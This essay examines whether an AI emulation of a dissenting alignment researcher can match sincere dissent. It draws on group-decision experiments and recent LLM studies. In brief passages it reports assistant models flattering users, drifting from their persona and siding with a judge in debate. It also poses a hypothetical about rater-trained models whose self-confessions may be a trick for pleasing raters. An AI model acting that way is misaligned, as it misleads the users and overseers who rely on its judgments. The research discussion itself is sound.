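Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a simulated dissenter can replace a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. They could choose from eight ranges, the highest over $525,000, and everyone favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the rest of the group were scripted. In some groups all the scripted members agreed with the participant, and in others one of them argued for a high award. The dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed they were the dissenter's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for them.

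Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a supposedly sincere dissenter wrote more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with her assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocacy, which didn't differ from each other. Assigning the role removed the benefit even when participants knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing.

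But the dissenters presented as sincere in these experiments were lines in a program in the first and an accomplice typing from a script in the second. The experiments varied what listeners believed about the speaker. They therefore provide a lot of evidence on Mill's point about pressure, but none on whether believers know better arguments or look harder for new ones, because the experimenters fixed the arguments in advance. If the result carries over to machines, a perfectly accurate emulation of Holm would still have the weaker effect, because her colleagues would know it was an emulation. Hiding this from them might restore the stronger effect, but it would mean deceiving them.

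### When groups really disagree

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three based on which option each person already preferred, so that some groups agreed from the start and others were split. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then observed whether each group mainly looked for information that supported the option it favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and the group's confidence in its choice helped explain the difference.

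*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, a later experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, measured whether 135 groups chose the best of four job candidates. A group could identify that candidate only by combining facts that different members held. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when nobody in them favoured the right candidate, so a dissenter can help a group without being right.

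Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, is more favourable to assigned critics. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that earlier research found both methods more effective than relying on expert advice without conflict. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also offers a rival plan.

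| Study | Comparison | Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's first experiment | Dissent believed sincere or assigned, same words | Thoughts listed afterwards | Sincere |
| Nemeth and colleagues | The same, with three kinds of advocate | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Real disagreement or an advocate | Bias in seeking information | Real disagreement |
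| Schwenk's meta-analysis | An advocate or no dissent | Quality of judgments | An advocate |

Most of these results are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's first experiment is harder to reconcile with the others, because the devil's advocate seemed to make people's thinking more one-sided. It could still be consistent with them, since a person may list more reasons for their old view and yet correct a mistake that the critic pointed out. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions but didn't measure whether people made more accurate decisions. Schwenk's average includes no comparison with a sincere dissenter who makes the same argument.

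Nemeth makes an exception for role-play that takes serious work. In an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes investors who have chosen a stock and then spend several days writing a memo against buying it, which they must defend under questioning. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". A language model could write the memo in a minute, but much of the benefit she describes goes to the person who writes it.

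Assigned and real dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that the tendency to keep investing in a losing option declined in groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the assigned role made it easier for the real dissenters to speak. If so, an emulation of Holm would help most in a laboratory where a few people already partly agree with her.

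### Machines that object

Language models have played devil's advocate in several experiments. The largest, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member held some facts that the others lacked. GPT-5 followed the chat in two thirds of the groups. When it judged that a message would help, it summarised the discussion, encouraged a quiet member or argued for an alternative to the emerging favourite. It was not told which candidate was best. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the best candidate. The figure rose to 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) when the model wrote to the whole group, and was the same when it wrote to members privately.

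This is a large gain, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the objections from that of the summaries and encouragement. The groups with GPT-5 also sent nearly 60 percent more messages of agreement and were more likely to vote unanimously. Because a group succeeded only if all three members chose correctly, some of the gain may have come from help in reaching agreement. The task suits an insincere critic, since the members already had the facts needed to correct the group.

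Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested objections on a problem with no single right answer. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting potholes and similar problems. After a first draft, one group reviewed its own work, another followed written steps for finding conflicts between the people affected, and a third received deliberately harsh objections from an AI agent. The third group knew the objections were synthetic. Its members edited 1.9 ideas each on average, compared with 1.6 in the group with written steps and 0.5 in the group that reviewed its own work.

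So the students took synthetic objections seriously, and one said it was hard not to think about points with some validity. But a page of instructions with no simulated opponent produced most of the same increase in editing, although only the agent's group often rewrote ideas rather than adding to them. All three groups reported little change in how they understood the goal, which is what a researcher like Holm would want to change. Students could also stop the system's objections more easily than a sincere colleague's, by marking parts of their design as closed to further objections, and 11 of the 15 did so.

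Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, come close to reversing Nemeth's experiment. They formed 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors and the junior to prefer different options, and the juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. In every group, an AI system wrote its own counterarguments. In half of the groups, it also let the junior send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

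The juniors rated how safe they felt disagreeing at 4.25 out of 7 with no AI, 4.08 when the AI wrote its own counterarguments, and 3.17 when it passed on the juniors' arguments. Several felt that the group had overlooked their points, and some seniors said they had given the messages less weight because they came from an AI. The juniors' objections were real but seem to have lost force because listeners thought nobody meant them, which fits Nemeth's finding that scripted objections gained force when listeners thought they were sincere. The comparison is imperfect because only 12 juniors used the private channel, the rewording changed their arguments, and the system posted only once every eight messages. The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time in any case.

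### More than a list of positions

These machines had to object for only a few minutes, whereas Holm has objected for ten years and responds when people argue back. A model trained as an assistant may give way under that pressure. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. They then told each model it would have to persuade a judge who leaned the other way, and let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. This could be a sensible tactic in a debate, but an emulation of Holm that did the same with her colleagues would soon defend approval training.

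Long conversations add to the problem, because an emulation might state Holm's objection perfectly in its first message and concede by the tenth. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists flattery and a gradual loss of character among the known faults of assistant models that imitate people. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that most studies treat a model's output as the result of a single trial, so they would miss the gradual loss of character.

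A user can tell the model never to concede, but then it will hold its position whatever the evidence, as Pauling did with vitamin C. Holm's positions depend on reasons. She would be unmoved if ten eminent colleagues repeated that better raters will solve the problem, but she might well reconsider if models trained on ratings kept admitting mistakes that no rater could have caught. Two emulations could match her on every published position, with one conceding in both cases and the other in neither. To tell them apart, a tester would have to present good and bad objections and compare each emulation's changes of mind with hers. Essays reveal little about what would change their author's mind unless she has already changed it in print, so an interviewer should ask her.

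A dissenter also has to notice things, as Warren did with his slide. The machines in these experiments responded to a group's chat or a student's draft, and the experimenters chose the problem. None of the experiments, with people or machines, tested whether a dissenter brings up a fact that wasn't part of the case. To bring up such a fact, an emulation would need access to a laboratory's raw results and some of Holm's sense of which ones are odd.

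### Caricature, the opposite failure

An emulation that avoids reverting to consensus may exaggerate instead. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) credits CoMPosT, a framework Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, as one of the first to measure caricature in language models. CoMPosT checks whether a model's imitation of a person differs from its default answer, and whether the person's defining traits crowd out the topic. The first check detects reversion, but a caricature passes it easily and fails only the second.

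Imagine that a laboratory's model, trained on human ratings, starts to point out its own mistakes to the raters. What should the laboratory do?

- *Consensus, and an emulation that reverts:* This is good news. Raters should reward the confessions so that the model makes more of them.
- *Caricature:* The confessions are another trick for pleasing raters. The laboratory should stop using ratings at once.
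- *Holm:* The confessions may be honest, because nobody has rewarded them yet. Raters should never see them, and the laboratory should compare them with mistakes it finds by other means.

Holm's answer follows from her old objection but also takes the new fact into account. The caricature's answer would be the same for almost any fact. A colleague who knew Holm only by reputation might still find the caricature the most convincing imitation.

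Making the emulation more or less contrarian doesn't solve this. The emulation captures that Holm is a doubter but not what she doubts, so a single setting raises or lowers its doubt about every proposal equally. In the invented figures below, a higher number means more doubt about a proposal relative to the field.

| Proposal | Holm | Setting 0 | Setting 10 | Setting 20 | Setting 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
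| Better human raters | 40 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| AI raters | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Inspecting a model's internal activity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Testing models before release | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total error** | | **60** | **60** | **60** | **100** |

Between 0 and 20, each step that moves the emulation closer to Holm on the two kinds of rater moves it the same distance away from her on the other two proposals, so the total error doesn't change. At 40, the emulation matches her view of human raters exactly but is badly wrong about her views on the proposals she supports. Only information about particular questions can reduce both errors together.

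Adding personal detail to supply that information can push the emulation back towards the average. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more elaborate descriptions made simulated people more alike, both inside the models and in their behaviour. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, compared descriptions of different lengths on 100 open-ended questions and seven models. A one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location made the opinions less varied on three of the models. Both studies used general descriptions of people, though, and a researcher's arguments about a topic should be more useful than her age.

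Moderate views may be especially hard to imitate. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which had five models play students with different degrees of ADHD, hypothesizes that simulations may be least reliable for partial, borderline profiles. Holm's profile is similarly partial, because she rejects one common method and accepts most of the others. She might be harder for a model to play than someone who rejects everything.

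Both failures can occur in the same system, as they did in Turchin's emulation of himself and in the survey emulations in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an early version of the study by Peng and colleagues.

### Does it matter who believes the argument?

An argument that colleagues can check themselves seems to be good or bad whoever makes it, and they should ignore its source. If a caricature of Holm finds an error in the code behind an experiment, the error is real and her colleagues should fix it.

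Often they can't check everything, and then Holm's objection is itself evidence. If the emulation is a caricature that objects to nearly every plan, its objection is no more informative than agreement from an emulation that always reverts to consensus, though its arguments may still be worth reading.

Sincerity also affects which arguments reach the reader. Holm publishes only the objections that convince her. A language model can write ten plausible objections to any plan, so getting one from it is no sign that the plan is worse than others. The quality of the writing doesn't help much to sort the good objections from the bad. When Carro and colleagues had another model compare arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as higher in quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. Yet the debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they "believed". The questions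 had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether rated quality or persuasiveness is the better guide.

Colleagues could therefore receive an emulation's objections as unsigned arguments and judge them on their merits. Holm could also read the best ones and sign those she agrees with. Her colleagues would then have a person who believes the objections and can answer questions about them, even though a machine wrote the first draft.

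## When is emulating an unorthodox researcher worth attempting?

Having Holm read and sign an emulation's best objections takes her time, and it works only while she is alive and willing. A laboratory with the money to build the emulation could instead spend it on her, or on some other way of finding ideas the field would miss.

### What an emulation can offer

Low retention matters less when runs are cheap and there is a way to tell good output from bad. Suppose one run in 200 produces an idea worth pursuing. If a run costs a dollar and a computer can test the results, a good idea costs about $200 plus the cost of the tests. If a person has to spend 20 minutes checking each result instead, finding a good idea takes about 67 hours of their time.

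*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to shorten the reading, which is to train small models to predict, before anyone runs the experiment, which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark. But the predictions rely on patterns in earlier work, so they may be least reliable for ideas that break those patterns.

A more modest use is screening research plans, which requires no new ideas from the emulation. If a laboratory writes 500 plans a year and Holm needs an hour for each, reading them all would take her three months. An emulation could read every plan and pass her the 30 or so to which her published objections seem to apply. Missing a few would do little harm, as long as nobody assumes she approves of the plans it doesn't pass on.

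Emulation is most worth attempting when the researcher has died or can no longer work. Students and followers have traditionally continued such a researcher's work, as du Toit did when he went on matching rocks across the Atlantic after Wegener's death. But some researchers have no followers, and an emulation may then be the only way to apply their thinking to a new problem. Its users can't ask the researcher to correct it, and they can't easily test it on the researcher's last papers, because the underlying language model was probably trained on them.

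### What it costs

Critics can reply that an emulation adds little on new problems, where a contrarian's view matters most. In the surveys, emulations recovered only about a tenth of what was particular to a person's view of a question, and a researcher's view of a new problem is probably harder to predict than a survey answer.

A finished emulation is easy to copy, but collecting the data and testing the emulation take much more work. Turchin spent about a month on the emulation of himself. Interviews and a proper retention test would also take many hours of the researcher's time.

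Money can also help a living contrarian directly, by paying for an assistant, computing or a few years of security. The record of the Howard Hughes biologists suggests that this can work, but nobody seems to have compared the effects of spending the same sum on a researcher and on an emulation.

Holm's assistant could be a generic model. If she spends half her time writing code and running experiments, and AI agents take over half of that work, she would have 75 percent of her time for thinking instead of 50 and could study nine problems a year instead of six. She would keep all her deviations from consensus unless she started asking the agents which problems to study.

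### Keeping the emulation near its sources

Supporters and critics may both be right, but about different questions. A laboratory could let the emulation answer questions close to Holm's writings and consult her on the rest. It would need a way to notice when the emulation has strayed too far from those writings.

One method is to ask the model each question three times, once with Holm's data, once with Varga's and once with neither. If all three answers agree, Holm's data have probably added nothing, and the answer shouldn't be attributed to her. The laboratory could also require the emulation to cite the passages it based its answer on, and have another model check whether they would support the opposite answer equally well.

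The emulation would easily pass this check on human ratings. It would find that Holm's essays support both sides on AI raters, and could send her one short question about whether being able to inspect the rater changes her objection. It would find no relevant passage on the private shorthand and would leave that problem to her. If she has to write 20 short replies a month at 15 minutes each, they take her five hours.

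The emulation's data should include Holm's replies but not the emulation's own answers. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) retrained small language models on their own output ten times. A single model soon became much worse at predicting real text, though replacing a tenth of the output with original text in each round reduced the damage. These were tiny models continuing encyclopedia articles, but an emulation that learns from its own mistaken guesses about Holm could drift in a similar way.

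### How much consensus does alignment have?

An emulation can only revert to consensus where one exists, and alignment researchers disagree about a lot. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 specialists, conducted for the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024.

| Topic | More common view | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| First human-level AI | Much like current language models: 7 | Quite different: 4 |
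| Main route to catastrophe | Takeover by a misaligned AI: 7 | Reject that story: 2 |
| Best research direction | Mechanistic interpretability: 6 | Against it: 2 |
| Regulation | Important: 7 | Not enthusiastic: 2 |

Mechanistic interpretability means working out how a neural network works from its internal parts. The counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. Still, none of the views in the table was recorded for a majority of the 17, and McLean found more disagreement than he had expected. The true range of views was probably wider, since nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part. The interviews are almost three years old, so the popular directions may have changed.

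On many alignment questions, "consensus" means the view of the largest camp. If a researcher belongs to a smaller camp, others already defend the same view and people can get it from a generic model, so the field loses little when an emulation of that researcher reverts to the consensus.

The loss is greater when almost everybody shares an assumption without noticing. Four of the specialists thought that people in the field don't think for themselves enough, and one suspected that many defer to others without realising it. Interviews about known controversies are unlikely to reveal such assumptions. A contrarian might reveal them, which is partly why she is useful.

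A generic model's usual answer may come from ordinary machine-learning papers or public debate rather than from alignment researchers, who have written far less. Anyone who builds an emulation should therefore check the generic model's answer to each question instead of assuming that it matches the specialists' view.

### Learning a researcher's taste from ratings

Judging an idea takes much less time than developing one, and people can judge well without being able to explain how. In *TIGER* (November 2026), Gu, Lin and colleagues tried to learn individual taste from such judgments. Five language models each wrote one idea for each of 400 research requests that people had submitted to an idea-generation service. Two PhD students and three language models then rated all 2,000 ideas.

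For each of these five judges, they trained a *reward model*, which predicts how much that judge will like an idea. They trained a small language model to write ideas that the reward model scores highly. Before scoring, another model rewrote each idea in plain language so that persuasive wording wouldn't raise the score, and a general quality check penalised ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to the literature.

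The reward models had to predict which of two ideas a student preferred, on requests they hadn't trained on.

| Whose ratings the model learned from | Correct for the first student | Correct for the second student |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Second student | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| One of the language models | 54 to 67% | 46 to 62% |

Guessing would be right half the time. With the first student's own ratings, the model beat guessing by 26.6 points, and with the other student's ratings it did only 1.9 points worse. For the second student, the model beat guessing by 30 points with the student's own ratings and did 5.3 points worse with the other's. Most of what the models learned was therefore a taste the two students shared. Holm and Varga might differ much more, in which case personal ratings would be more useful.

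The students also compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The first student preferred their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce 19 or more about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence. Neither student judged ideas from the other's generator, which would have been the best test of personalisation. The language-model judges did, and each chose its own generator's ideas more often.

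With one of those models as the judge, the complete system beat a version without personal taste in 51 of 76 comparisons, and a version without the general quality check in 69 of 76. The quality check seems to have contributed more than personal taste.

Holm would need about 33 hours to rate 2,000 ideas at a minute each. The ratings might reveal habits she has never described, such as distrusting results that fit their author's theory too neatly. But she could rate only ideas that the language models had proposed. If no model suggested studying the plain-English messages, her ratings wouldn't show directly that she would have suggested it. This makes the method more promising for filtering an emulation's output than for generating her ideas.

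### Spreading ideas across many researchers

An alternative to imitating one unusual person is to try to stop everyone in a field from getting the same suggestion. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for this, DivAlign, in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. They tested it in July 2026 with the profiles of 95 AI researchers.

DivAlign summarises each researcher's past work, tools and unsolved problems, and a language model proposes five directions for each person. The model then scores each direction's fit by whether the researcher could carry it out, understand the literature and learn something from it. For each person, the system picks the direction with the highest fit score after subtracting a penalty for similarity to the closest direction it has already picked for somebody else.

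| Information and choice | Similarity to the closest other idea | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Biography and paper titles, one idea | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one idea | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting of five ideas | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, penalty for overlap | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Comparing several candidates across the whole group reduced near-duplicates, but detailed profiles alone did not. A stronger language model made the ideas more alike, raising the best-of-five figure from 0.663 to 0.689. Anyone emulating many researchers should therefore not expect personal data to make the emulations' ideas differ, and may need to coordinate the emulations.

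The similarity scores depend on an embedding model, and the judgments of fit came from a language model. But in a small blind comparison, AI researchers more often than not also preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to those based on biographies and titles, for their range, distinctness and quality.

DivAlign is a method for finding a project that suits a researcher, which may not be the one that researcher would choose. It could keep ten of Holm's colleagues from all building translators for the private shorthand, but it wouldn't lead anyone to ask, as she does, whether the shorthand is a problem.

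### Searching where few researchers look

A computer can also look for unorthodox ideas by modelling how most researchers think and avoiding the ideas they would probably have. In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) questioned whether machines that mimic human abilities are the best investment when the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers. They proposed building "alien" systems that suggest ideas people are unlikely to think of.

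The information scientist Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. One group of papers had linked the disorder to thick blood, and another had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody worked in both areas, but Swanson connected the two findings. Experiments later supported his suggestion.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this into a general method. They built a network of papers, authors, materials and useful properties, such as the ability to treat a disease. If a short chain of authors connects a material to a property, somebody will probably think of combining them soon. A separate model estimates from the published text whether the combination is plausible. A setting between −1 and 1 controls how the two scores are mixed. Negative values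 favour combinations that researchers are likely to think of soon, positive values favour those they are unlikely to think of soon, and zero ranks combinations by plausibility alone.

Most of the searches used literature from before 2001, and their suggestions were checked against later discoveries. As the setting rose above zero, the suggestions soon stopped matching what scientists went on to discover, but their scientific promise held up until about 0.4. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3. At 1, the method ignores plausibility and may suggest nonsense. The estimates of promise came from physical calculations and protein data, not new experiments, and each suggestion only paired one material with one property.

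In *The Alien Space of Science* (March 2026), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues applied the approach to AI research. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas. One small model learned which ideas fit together in a paper, and another learned which combinations existing authors were likely to produce. They scored all 3.35 million sets of three ideas, kept 300 that were plausible but unlikely to occur to anyone, and had Claude write each one up.

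These 300 ideas amounted to 225 distinct ones by the Vendi score. Claude alone produced the equivalent of 57 when asked 300 separate times, but 198 when it chose all 300 in one session with its earlier choices in context. This simple change to the request achieved most of the gain. Human raters gave the alien ideas and the ones Claude produced in separate requests the same average quality, though they saw only ten of each.

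The alien ideas also seemed to keep their original focus better. When an automated system developed ten of Claude's ideas into reports, the number centred on interpretability rose from two to eight. None of the ten alien ideas shifted toward interpretability.

In a test on real papers, Artiles and colleagues used only data from before 2025 to choose 10,000 combinations out of 1.14 million. A random choice would have included about 12 that first appeared in 2025. Choosing by plausibility alone found 29, and combining plausibility with moderate avoidance of the crowd found 40. Strong avoidance found none, though some of its suggestions may need more than a year to appear. Two of the researchers run a company that sells research-discovery tools, so an independent test would be useful.

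In the same study, the model tried to match the visible work of each of 1,983 new authors to a hidden paper by that author that shared none of its ideas. It ranked a correct match above an incorrect one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that an author's earlier topics reveal little about their work on an unrelated one. The model saw only lists of ideas, though, and a language model with the full papers might do much better.

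Crowd-avoiding search can combine existing ideas in new ways, but it can't introduce an idea the literature lacks. It also has trouble telling combinations that researchers have overlooked from ones they avoid for good reason. It would miss most of what makes Holm unorthodox, because her contribution is to argue that the consensus is wrong about human ratings and AI raters, which are among the field's most crowded topics.

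### Telling agents to question assumptions

A user can also ask generic models to dissent. Du and Chung tested a simulated research community called Station in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026). Six agents built on three companies' models choose their own projects, run experiments and publish papers for each other. After the agent built on OpenAI's model publishes a paper, it becomes the Supervisor and stops running experiments. It makes each of the others commit to a direction for at least 60 rounds and rejects nearly all requests to switch early.

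Every 50 rounds, each agent also reviews its own work using one of 11 prompts chosen at random. One is an instruction to list up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on, then challenge at least one by experiment. Another is an instruction to choose a leader in the field and adopt that person's research taste, a very light form of emulation.

Du and Chung gave the agents the questions behind three published papers, without the answers. Station recovered 62.7 percent of the papers' main findings on average, while the other systems tested recovered 14 to 21 percent. On one of the three problems, removing both the Supervisor and the reviews lowered Station's score from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, and the agents changed direction sooner. This suggests that rules can supply some of a contrarian's persistence without any data about a person.

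Du and Chung removed all the prompts together with the Supervisor, so the experiment doesn't show what the prompt about assumptions contributed. Recovering published findings is also a poor measure of unorthodoxy. When an author of one of the papers rated 24 agent proposals that went beyond it, 75 percent scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concentrated on minor details. Agents can be told to depart from consensus, but someone with judgment still has to decide which departures matter.

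### A decision worked through

Suppose a laboratory expects 40 new problems next year on which Holm would probably disagree with the field, such as the private shorthand. In a retention test it has already run on 40 similar problems, the emulation proposed her approach on 10 and the generic model on 4. The laboratory then asked Holm to spend an afternoon writing down her basic premises on one page. With that page in its prompt, the generic model proposed her approach on 7. The generic model with this page is the best automated alternative, so the emulation has to beat its score of 7.

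Each system proposes something unorthodox on 20 of the 40 problems and returns the consensus on the rest. Reviewers spend two hours on each unorthodox proposal, or 40 hours per system, and recognise half of the proposals that match Holm's approach. The emulation therefore yields 5 usable approaches and the page yields 3.5. If finishing and maintaining the emulation takes 160 hours of skilled work, that is about 107 hours for each of the 1.5 extra approaches.

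The same 160 hours would cover a month of Holm's own work, in which she could settle one problem and give her reasons. The emulation's extra proposals would take less time to produce, but somebody would still have to spend about a month on each before the laboratory could rely on it. So the laboratory should use the page and spend the 160 hours on Holm's work.

Other assumptions would change the result:

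| Change | Extra approaches | Extra hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 107 |
| Reviewers recognise nine in ten | 2.7 | 59 |
| The emulation makes 40 unorthodox proposals, with no more matches | 1.5 | 133 |
| 400 problems instead of 40 | 15 | 11 |
| The page also finds 10 | 0 | No gain |
| Holm has died, and a colleague's page finds 5 | 2.5 | 64 |

The number of problems matters most, because the laboratory builds the emulation only once. Holm's death has a larger effect than it appears from the table, because the laboratory could no longer spend the 160 hours on Holm herself.

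Running the emulation more often might not strengthen the case for using it. If reversion is random, 20 runs per problem would produce Holm's approach at least once on 99.7 percent of the problems, but 20 runs with the page would do so on 97.9 percent. The emulation's advantage would almost disappear, and the reviewers would have more to read. The emulation would keep an advantage only on problems where the page would never lead to her approach.

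The laboratory also can't be sure the advantage exists, since a difference of three problems in 40 could easily be luck. Finally, the calculation assumes that Holm's approaches are worth finding. If their chance of success is below the toy model's break-even point, a more faithful emulation only produces more approaches that aren't worth trying.

### Who and what to emulate

The best candidates for emulation are researchers whose unusual views follow from a few premises that are hard to explain in a page. They have also left a long record of judgments, including reviews, rejected ideas and changes of mind, and are dead or too busy to answer questions. Holm meets some of these conditions. Varga is a poor candidate, however much he has written, because his odd opinions are unrelated.

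Emulating an unorthodox researcher is most worth attempting for tasks that come up often, stay close to the researcher's writings, and have answers that can be checked quickly, such as looking for a known kind of flaw in hundreds of research plans. Choosing what a field should study next is a poor fit, because the question comes up rarely, the answer may take years to check, and the researcher would have wanted a month to think about it.

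A laboratory that isn't sure whether to attempt an emulation can start by giving the page to a generic model. The model may still miss Holm's approach on problems where she can point to the old review or essay that would have led to it. If so, her records contain something the page left out, and an emulation might recover it.
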